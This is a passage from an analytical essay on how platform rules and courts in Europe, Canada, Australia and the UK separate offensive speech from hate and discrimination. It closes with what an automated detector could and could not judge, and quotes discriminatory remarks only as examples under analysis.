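Platforms' written rules on hate speech mostly grew broader until 2023. *Scope Creep*, a study by the think tank The Future of Free Speech (2023), examined eight platforms' rules since their founding and found that they had come to cover much more content and many more protected characteristics. There were exceptions. YouTube's original rule named slurs and "malicious stereotypes", but the company deleted both terms in 2008 (The Future of Free Speech, 2023). Tumblr's 2018 rule explicitly distinguished offence from hate, stating that content might be offensive without encouraging violence or hatred (The Future of Free Speech, 2023).

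Meta reversed direction on January 7, 2025, when it narrowed its rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed it from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". Meta's *Hateful Conduct* still defines the conduct as a direct attack on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, because of a protected characteristic. The definition does not depend on anybody's reaction. What changed was the list of things that count as an attack. The table compares Meta's earlier rule with the one in force in November 2026:

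| Statement | Earlier rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe that males are superior to females" | Banned by name | No longer listed |
| Describing women as household objects | Banned by name | No longer listed |
| Saying that gay people are mentally ill | Banned | Allowed |
| Arguing that women should not be soldiers or police officers | Banned as economic exclusion | Allowed |
| Claiming without support that one race is innately less intelligent | Banned as a statement of inferiority | Banned |
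| Comparing Black people to apes | Banned | Banned |
| Swearing at a protected group | Banned, with an exception for some break-ups | Banned, with the same exception |

"Men are better leaders than women" very probably broke Meta's earlier rule, since it ranks one sex above the other, but it probably doesn't break the current one. Swearing at women as a group usually still breaks the rule. In Samory and colleagues' terms, Meta now tolerates more discriminatory opinions but still bans much of the uncivil wording.

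Not all of the change went in that direction. Meta also stopped listing simple expressions of dislike, such as "I don't like" followed by the name of a group, which express a feeling more than a stereotype. And it still bans some prejudices even when people express them politely, including the claim that Jews control financial institutions and calls to deny a group its political rights.

Meta explains several of the new exceptions by pointing to political and religious debate about gender and sexuality. That could be a reason to leave a statement up, but it doesn't affect whether the statement is discriminatory. Under the current rule, a user may not say that Muslims are mentally ill but may say it of gay people. Under a system with a separate public judgement, both statements would be judged the same way, and Meta could then argue openly that one of them should stay up because of its place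 in political debate, instead of changing what counts as an attack, as it has done.

The published rule may not show exactly what changed in practice. The Independent noted that the public version only summarises longer internal rules, which Meta usually keeps secret, so deleting a line from it doesn't prove that moderators now allow what that line described.

### The Oversight Board's response

The Oversight Board's rulings of April 2025 were its first since Meta changed the rule. The change did not affect their outcomes, but the Board criticised Meta for announcing it "hastily" and without publishing any assessment of its effect on human rights. It asked Meta to assess that effect, particularly on immigrants, LGBT people and countries outside the West, and to report on this every six months.

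Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), a case page updated in June 2025, says that the company had considered the risks in advance and would assess whether the Board's recommendation was feasible. The Board also recommended a change to how moderators treat attacks on part of a group. Meta's moderators allow even severe attacks if it is unclear whether the writer means more than half of the group's members, so a post about "lots of" immigrants can stay up when a post about immigrants in general might be removed. The Board wanted moderators to assume that a writer means the whole group unless the post clearly refers to a smaller part of it. Meta rejected this outright, saying it would restrict legitimate speech and place an undue burden on users to explain themselves. It accepted that some people might find the permitted posts offensive.

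That concession leaves part of the objection unanswered. Someone who writes that lots of immigrants are rapists may be spreading the same stereotype as someone who leaves out "lots of", and whether readers take offence is a separate question. Meta's concern about legitimate speech is serious, because people need to be able to discuss crimes by particular immigrants, but a rule that depends on the word "lots" is easy to evade.

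The same confusion arose over the word "transgenderism", which Meta had used in the new rule. The Board recommended removing it. GLAAD, an American LGBT advocacy group, argues that describing a person's transgender identity as a concept or ideology makes it seem open to debate and helps to justify discrimination. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that Meta said it would consider other terms, but that clear explanations sometimes require "language considered offensive to some". Meta's reply was about offence, although the critics had complained about discrimination. The word was still in the rule in November 2026.

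The new rule's effect on what people post is hard to measure. The ADL (Anti-Defamation League), which campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. It sensibly used separate classifiers for antisemitism and toxicity, and blamed Meta's changes for a rise in antisemitic comments. But its data begin on January 1, 2025, only six days before Meta's announcement, so there is little earlier data for comparison. According to JNS, a Jewish news agency, Meta called the method flawed and said the old rule would also have allowed all but one of the report's examples. If that is right, the deleted lines can't explain those comments, although weaker enforcement might have encouraged people to write others.

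### Twenty-nine versions of the rules

Karg's *Would it stay up?* compares written rules more systematically, using 29 versions from nine platforms between 2022 and 2026. Karg gives each version to CoPE, the model that Chakrabarti and colleagues trained to follow a written policy, and asks whether the rule would allow a particular statement. Some statements make derogatory claims about migrants, trans people, gay people, men or Dalits. Others criticise policies or religious teachings and should stay up. Since the statement and model stay the same, a change in the verdict should come from a change in the rule.

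The method also allows for actions other than removal. X, TikTok, LinkedIn and Truth Social mention milder outcomes in their rules, so Karg asks CoPE separately about removal, reduced reach and labels. He found that asking about two outcomes at once altered the model's answers, much as Reiter and colleagues found when they asked models about hate and offence together. The other five platforms may also use milder actions and describe them in their passages on enforcement, which Karg leaves out. Truth Social has no rule on hate speech, so he uses its general guidelines.

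Snapchat bans content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds that include religion and immigration status. CoPE wrongly classified criticism of immigration policy as a violation of some versions of this rule, and criticism of a religious teaching as a violation of the 2022 version, with confidence of up to 79%. It made a similar mistake with TikTok's 2023 rule. Karg blames the short, broad wording, which gives the model little help in distinguishing an attack on people from criticism of an idea. Meta's rule draws that distinction in its opening definition. A company that wants a model to separate discrimination from offence to believers should probably do the same.

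HateDecide showed that models can respond to a new definition in ways nobody intended, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that the rule's meaning changed. Karg marks verdicts with less than 65% confidence as borderline and links each verdict to the text of the rule, so readers can check whether the new wording justifies the verdict.

He also stresses that the comparison covers only platforms' written rules, and X shows how far practice can differ from them. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026) identified and reported 464 posts published in the United States between January and September 2026. In 194 posts, Muslims were described as vermin, a cancer or something similar. Another 160 called for people to burn mosques, and 110 called for people to kill Muslims. The researchers found the posts with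 X's own search tool, using phrases as plain as "burn the mosques". None of the posts used coded language, so subtle stereotypes or attempts to evade detection can't explain why they were still visible.

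## How the law separates offence from discrimination

In many countries, the calls to burn mosques that stayed up on X could be crimes, regardless of the site's rules. But most speech disputed in content moderation is lawful, and a law restricting some of it would have to depend on how a listener actually felt, what a reasonable person would conclude, or how the statement is likely to affect the group it concerns. Judges have mostly refused to decide cases on the basis of hurt feelings, but they have also left most discriminatory statements lawful.

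### The right to offend

In 1971 British police seized copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a handbook for schoolchildren that included a section on sex, and its publisher, Richard Handyside, was later convicted under the obscenity laws. He took his case to Strasbourg, where the European Court of Human Rights declared in the *Handyside case* (1976) that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" the state or any part of the population, as well as inoffensive ones.

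Lawyers often quote that passage, but Handyside lost, as the children's rights organisation CRIN notes in its summary, *Handyside v the United Kingdom*. English obscenity law depended on whether a book tended to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers, not on whether it shocked anyone, and the Strasbourg judges let the British authorities assess that danger. The case therefore establishes that causing offence is not enough for speech to lose its legal protection, though offensive speech can still be restricted on other grounds.

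The same court has not applied the principle consistently. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v Austria* (1994), it upheld Austria's seizure of a film that mocked God, Jesus and Mary, partly to protect the religious feelings of Catholics in the Tyrol. That is close to treating offence as a harm in itself. Waldron could not defend the ruling on grounds of dignity, because he would protect believers but not their beliefs.

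### Six conditions for a crime

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, obliges states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In 2012 experts brought together by the UN's human rights office met in Morocco to work out how serious such speech has to be. Their answer, OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action*, contains a threshold test with six parts. According to Faith4Rights' *Threshold test* (2022), a statement should count as a crime only if it meets all of them:

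1. **Context.** The social and political situation at the time makes discrimination, hostility or violence more likely.
2. **Speaker.** The speaker has a position or reputation that gives the words weight with this audience.
3. **Intent.** The speaker means to incite people against the group. Carelessness is not enough.
4. **Content and form.** The words are provocative and direct enough to amount to incitement.
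5. **Extent.** The statement is public and reaches enough people to matter.
6. **Likelihood, including imminence.** There is a reasonable probability that the speech will lead to action against the group.

None of the six conditions concerns whether anybody took offence. The sign in Waldron's example, which tells people not to serve Muslims or let them in, clearly meets the fourth condition because it explicitly calls for discrimination. But if an unknown person taped up one copy in a quiet town, it would probably not meet the conditions on speaker, extent and likelihood. The same words from a popular politician during a week of riots might meet all six. "Men are better leaders than women" would fail the test almost anywhere, since it doesn't call for any action.

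The threshold is high because it applies to criminal law. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of human rights institutions, explains that the plan treats criminal penalties as a last resort and describes two milder categories of speech. The first may justify civil penalties, such as damages, and the second deserves no penalty but still raises concern about tolerance and respect for other people's rights. Most polite stereotypes would belong in the second category, so a government can call them discriminatory without punishing anyone.

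The plan is guidance and does not bind courts. It also does not weight the six parts or set cut-off points for them, so two judges could apply it carefully to the same speech and disagree about whether violence was likely.

### Four flyers in Saskatchewan

Judges in Canada have had to separate hatred from offence more precisely, because some of the country's human rights laws used to ban both. William Whatcott distributed anti-gay flyers in Saskatchewan, and four people complained. One flyer was titled "Keep Homosexuality out of Saskatoon's Public Schools!" and another "Sodomites in our Public Schools" (Canadian Media Lawyers, *Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v. Whatcott*, 2013). The other two were identical copies of a page of classified advertisements with handwritten comments added.

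The province's human rights code banned publications that expose people to hatred because of a protected characteristic. It also banned any publication that "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity of" people on the same basis. A tribunal found that all four flyers broke the code, and a judge agreed. The province's Court of Appeal found that none did.

In *Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v. Whatcott* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on exposing people to hatred in Saskatchewan's human rights code as a reasonable limit on free expression, but struck out the words about ridicule and dignity. The ban was meant to reduce discrimination. Ridicule can hurt badly without leading anyone to treat the targeted group worse, so the judges saw no sufficient connection between banning it and that purpose.

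The court also revised a definition of hatred from a 1990 case. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v Whatcott (2013)* (2013) explains that judges must set aside their own opinions and consider what a reasonable person who knows the context would think. "Hatred" covers only extreme feelings, which the court described as detestation and vilification. Judges must decide whether the publication is likely to expose the group to such feelings from other people, not how repugnant its ideas are or how much they upset the complainant.

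Under this test, Whatcott's first two flyers broke the law. They gave readers a reason to shun gay men by portraying them as diseased and as a danger to children. His annotated advertisements were about the same group but did not break the law, however offensive they were.

The reasonable person in this test is an observer who predicts how a flyer will affect its readers' view of gay people. Because the test relies partly on prediction, Simpson's complaint about missing evidence applies to it. The Supreme Court did not require proof that the flyers had caused discrimination. It let lawmakers act on a reasoned fear of harm, a lower standard than a social scientist would set.

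The hatred that the judges continued to ban is closer to Waldron's idea of an attack on dignity than the speech covered by the words they struck out, even though those words included "affronts the dignity". The struck-out words covered belittling remarks that leave a group's equal status intact, whereas hatred threatens people's acceptance in society.

### A comedian and a disabled singer

Jérémy Gabriel became well known in Quebec as a child singer. He has Treacher Collins syndrome, which affected his face and hearing. The comedian Mike Ward mocked him in a stage show and in videos, and in one routine joked about having tried to drown him. Gabriel's classmates repeated the jokes. A human rights tribunal ordered Ward to pay damages to Gabriel and his mother, and the Court of Appeal cancelled only the mother's award, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Comedian's jokes about young disabled singer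 did not amount to discrimination*.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ward v. Quebec* (2021), a majority overturned the rest. Global News (2021) reported that the judges divided five to four. Quebec's human rights charter protects people from discrimination in their right to dignity, and the majority wanted to stop that right from turning into a right not to be offended. Osler's *Supreme Court tightens discrimination and strengthens freedom of expression*, a law firm's commentary, sets out the two things that someone in Gabriel's position now has to prove:

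- a reasonable person who knows the circumstances would see the remarks as inciting others to vilify the target, or to detest the target's humanity, on a prohibited ground such as disability
- a reasonable person would think the remarks, in their context, likely to lead to discriminatory treatment of the target.

The majority thought that a reasonable person who understood Ward's style of comedy would neither take the jokes as an invitation to detest Gabriel nor expect them to lead to discrimination. Gabriel's distress was real, but neither of these judgments depended on it.

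The majority also decided that Ward had picked Gabriel because he was famous, not because he was disabled. This part of the ruling is less convincing. Fame may explain why Ward chose Gabriel over another teenager, but much of the material was about Gabriel's disability, and a comedian can have two reasons for a joke. The four dissenting judges saw the case as being about a disabled child's right not to be publicly humiliated and bullied. They also applied the reasonable person standard but reached the opposite conclusion.

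That near-even split is a reason to expect less from a written definition. Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines brought annotators close to agreement on short tweets, but nine of the most experienced judges in Canada, with a full record of the facts and months to think, disagreed about one set of jokes.

### Canada's Combatting Hate Act

Canada has since extended its criminal law. Parliament passed Bill C-9, the Combatting Hate Act, on June 18, 2026. The Act took effect on July 18, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada's stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026).

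The Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026) makes it an offence to wilfully promote hatred against an identifiable group by displaying certain terrorist or hate symbols in public. CCCC's *Bill C-9* (2026), a blog post by a Canadian Christian charity association, reports that the Senate added the noose to the list. The display must wilfully promote hatred, so a museum that exhibits a noose to teach visitors about lynching does not commit the offence, and neither does a reporter who photographs a swastika on a synagogue wall. Even if the exhibit deeply upset a passer-by, that would not make it criminal.

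The government's bill, as introduced in 2025, defined hatred as an emotion that involves detestation or vilification and is stronger than disdain or dislike. It added that a statement doesn't promote hatred solely because it "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". This wording separates offence from hate about as explicitly as a bill could, although the distinction depends mostly on the meaning of "vilification".

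The most disputed change was the repeal of a religious defence. Canadians accused of wilfully promoting hatred could previously defend themselves by showing that they had expressed an opinion on a religious subject or text in good faith. openparliament.ca's *Combatting Hate Act* lists the repeal among the bill's effects, and CCCC describes how faith groups and civil liberties organisations failed to have the defence restored. Prosecutors still have to prove that the speaker wilfully promoted hatred, so the repeal does not make offensive sermons criminal. But preachers who are unsure where disapproval ends and vilification begins can no longer take reassurance from the defence.

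### When a statute contains the word "offend"

Section 18C of Australia's Racial Discrimination Act seems to make offence a basis for liability, which the Canadian judges refused to do. It makes a public act unlawful if the act is reasonably likely to "offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate" a person or group, and is done because of that person's or group's race, colour or national or ethnic origin. A breach is not a crime, but a court can order a remedy.

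The leading recent case began on the day Queen Elizabeth II died in September 2022. Mehreen Faruqi, a Greens senator who had migrated from Pakistan, tweeted condolences to those who knew the Queen but wrote that she could not mourn "the leader of a racist empire". Pauline Hanson, the leader of the One Nation party, replied that Faruqi had taken every advantage of Australia and should "pack your bags and piss off back to Pakistan". Faruqi sued and won in the Federal Court of Australia in *Faruqi v Hanson* (2024). Three judges of the same court unanimously dismissed Hanson's appeal in *Hanson v Faruqi* on July 27, 2026.

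The appeal judges set out how to decide whether an act is likely to offend a group:

1. Identify the people whom the act could foreseeably affect.
2. Work out what the ordinary, reasonable members of that group are like.
3. Assess how they would probably react, leaving out extreme or untypical reactions.

The chance of such a reaction has to be real, not remote. The judges also confirmed earlier rulings that the section covers only "profound and serious effects", not "mere slights", even though "offend" is a mild word.

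The test depends on an imaginary member of the targeted group. The judges rejected the average Australian as the standard because they might then apply the views of people who had never experienced the insult. They also rejected the complainant's actual feelings, because if even unreasonable feelings counted, nobody could tell in advance whether a remark was lawful, and people would keep quiet to be safe.

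An earlier case, *Clarke v Nationwide News*, shows how much depends on the choice of imaginary person. Three Aboriginal boys had died in a crash in a stolen car, and a newspaper's website published readers' comments about the boys, their families and Aboriginal people in general. Their mother sued. Her lawyers wanted the judge to take the viewpoint of a local Aboriginal parent whose children had just died. He thought this would make the test indistinguishable from asking how she felt in her grief, so he instead took the viewpoint of adult members of the local Aboriginal community, including parents and carers.

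People's actual reactions still count as evidence. Faruqi described her reaction, nine other people with experience of racism described theirs, and three academics testified about racism and the history of telling migrants to go back where they came from. Hanson argued that the decision should not have relied on Faruqi's reaction at all. The appeal judges disagreed, because a court without such evidence may not know how a reasonable member of the group would react. But nobody has to prove that anyone was actually offended, and proof of offence doesn't settle the case.

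This precaution is sensible because the test resembles the vicarious offence that Weerasooriya and colleagues measured, and their annotators were bad at predicting what would offend people with different politics. A judge who relied only on imagination might do no better.

### Offence plus a racial reason

The trial judge found Hanson's tweet much worse than rude. He thought its message to Faruqi was that, as an immigrant, she was a second-class citizen who should be grateful and keep quiet. He found it intimidating partly because such attacks silence people and encourage others to repeat them, which leaves members of the group feeling "that their place in Australia is vulnerable". This harm is very close to Waldron's loss of assurance, although the judge was applying a statute about offence.

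Section 18C also requires that the speaker acted because of race or origin. Hanson testified that she was responding to Faruqi's attitude. Under the Act, however, race need only be one reason, even a minor one, and the trial judge could not satisfactorily explain the tweet without reference to Faruqi's colour, national origin and Muslim identity. Ward's argument about fame would have been harder to win under a rule like this.

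The two conditions resemble the two questions a well-designed annotation form would ask, but speech breaches the section only if it meets both. "Are you fucking stupid?" may offend a senator, but it is lawful without a racial reason. A kindly stereotype about a race meets the second condition but will often fail the first, because a reasonable person may not find it seriously offensive. The section therefore misses some polite discrimination, and it doesn't cover sexism.

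Even a statement that meets both conditions can be lawful. Section 18D exempts artistic work, genuine academic or scientific discussion, fair reporting and fair comment, provided the speaker acts reasonably and in good faith. An offensive scientific paper might qualify if researchers discuss it at a conference. Hanson claimed fair comment, but the judges saw no rational relationship between the issues Faruqi had raised and telling her to leave the country.

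The trial judge declared the tweet unlawful and ordered Hanson to delete it and pay costs. He refused to order anti-racism training or a donation, or to ban her from using such phrases in future.

The Spectator Australia's *Hanson has three routes to victory over 18C* (2026) reported on August 29 that Hanson had since applied to the High Court, Australia's highest court, for permission to appeal. Greene, in *Pauline Hanson takes Mehreen Faruqi racial discrimination case to High Court*, quotes her complaint that Australians are afraid to speak honestly about race and immigration. The Federal Court has found section 18C constitutional, and the section remains in force unless the High Court or Parliament changes that.

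Her worry about fear deserves an answer, because a person deciding whether to post can't consult the precedents on "profound and serious effects". Someone who reads only the statute will think that merely offending people is unlawful, and may say less than the law permits. Replacing "offend" with words that describe what the judges require would reduce that risk with little harm to people in Faruqi's position.

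### Recording what a listener perceived

Police in England and Wales relied more on the listener's perception than any of these courts did. Hampshire PCC's *PCC backs calls for non-crime hate incidents to be scrapped* (2025) explains that a non-crime hate incident is not a crime, but somebody perceives it as motivated by hostility or prejudice towards a characteristic such as race or gender.

The practice goes back to the 1999 Macpherson inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. Police had failed to treat the killing as racist, so the inquiry recommended recording an incident as racist whenever the victim or anyone else perceived it that way. If officers tend to miss racism, their judgement is a poor basis for deciding which reports to keep. Cercas Curry and colleagues make a similar argument about annotators who lack the relevant experience.

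People can perceive hostility without being offended. A woman might calmly report that a neighbour's remarks were racist because she wants the police to notice a pattern. But under a rule that accepts any perception of hostility, the police cannot distinguish her report from that of someone who is merely offended. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police guidance interfered unlawfully with free expression. The case was brought by a man whose tweets about transgender people had been recorded as a non-crime hate incident. A stricter code followed in 2023. The College of Policing's *New Code and guidance for non-crime hate incidents* tells officers not to record trivial or irrational reports, or those with no basis for concluding that hostility was the motive. Suella Braverman, then home secretary, said that police would no longer record incidents "simply because someone is offended".

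Even the stricter system is now being replaced. The Independent reported that the Metropolitan Police had stopped investigating these incidents. On March 31, 2026, the College of Policing's *Major reforms for police hate incident recording* (2026) announced the replacement, after a review with the National Police Chiefs' Council. The government accepted the proposals and promised to implement them fully by the end of 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Policing and Crime* (2026). Police will still record some incidents, but only for a genuine policing purpose.

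The College of Policing's *Major reforms for police hate incident recording* specifies that the new records won't use words such as "victim" and "suspect". Those words turned one person's perception into something like a finding against another. A report can be a good reason to look into an incident, but it doesn't establish what happened, and the same is true of a user's complaint to a website.

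### Filters for lawful hate

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) takes another approach to hateful speech that is not illegal. Section 15 requires the largest services, as far as is proportionate, to offer adults features they can use "if they wish to increase their control" over certain content. These features must either make users less likely to encounter the content or warn them about what it is.

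The draft *User Empowerment Assessment Guidance* from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, covers material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It also covers abuse that targets people because of race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment, and material that incites hatred against them. LexBlog's *UK online safety update* (2026) notes that Ofcom's descriptions of this content closely follow its existing guidance on content harmful to children.

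The practical details were still unsettled in July 2026, when SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026) reported that Ofcom had published its register of the services concerned and draft rules for the largest, such as Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat.

Even when discriminatory posts are lawful, a classifier does not need to account for each user's taste to identify them, because the same definition of abuse about a protected characteristic applies to every user. Each user decides only whether to see such posts.

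In another sense it does. An earlier version of the bill would have required the largest services to set out how they would deal with some lawful content harmful to adults. The government dropped this in 2022 and relied on filters instead, so whether lawful hate stays up for people who don't use the filters depends on each company's rules. The Act also lists hatred alongside content about eating disorders. Someone recovering from an eating disorder can avoid much of the harm by not seeing such posts, but a filter does far less against hatred, for the same reason it would not have helped the father in Waldron's example.

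The list leaves out polite discrimination too. "Women need to be protected" is not abusive and doesn't incite hatred, so a service could meet its duty without giving users a way to hide it. Users who want to avoid benevolent sexism will have to rely on tools that services choose to offer.

### What a detector could and couldn't judge

A company might want software that predicts whether a post breaks one of these rules. The words of the post would supply only part of what it needs:

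| Rule | Evidence in the post | Facts from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Rabat threshold | A call for discrimination, hostility or violence against a group | Political situation, speaker's influence and intent, audience, risk that people will act |
| *Whatcott* | Claims that vilify a protected group, for example as a danger to children | Where it appeared, and how its readers would probably respond |
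| *Ward* | Words that invite others to detest someone on a prohibited ground | Why the speaker chose this target, whether it was comedy, likely treatment of the target |
| Canada's symbol offence | A listed symbol | Whether the person displayed it in public in order to promote hatred |
| Section 18C | A serious insult or threat, and any reference to race or origin | Who could see it, the group's experience, the speaker's reasons, any exemption |
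| Online Safety Act filters | Abuse or incitement that targets a listed characteristic | Whether this user has switched the filter on |

The Online Safety Act is the least demanding standard for a detector, because its content definition does not require proof of motive and an error hides or reveals a post for only one person. A model must still distinguish abuse from a quotation of it. The criminal tests are the most demanding, because training on comments cannot teach a model whether a speaker meant to incite violence in a particular place on a particular occasion.

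A detector could also assess the text correctly but misjudge the case because it lacks context. Hanson's tweet did not mention Islam or skin colour. The judges inferred messages about both from Faruqi's identity, what was publicly known about her and the long history of the phrase. They also had evidence of Hanson's earlier statements when they considered her reasons for posting the tweet. If a man in Sydney posted "piss off back to Pakistan" to his visiting cousin after losing to him at cricket, a model that saw only those words would have to give both posts the same score.
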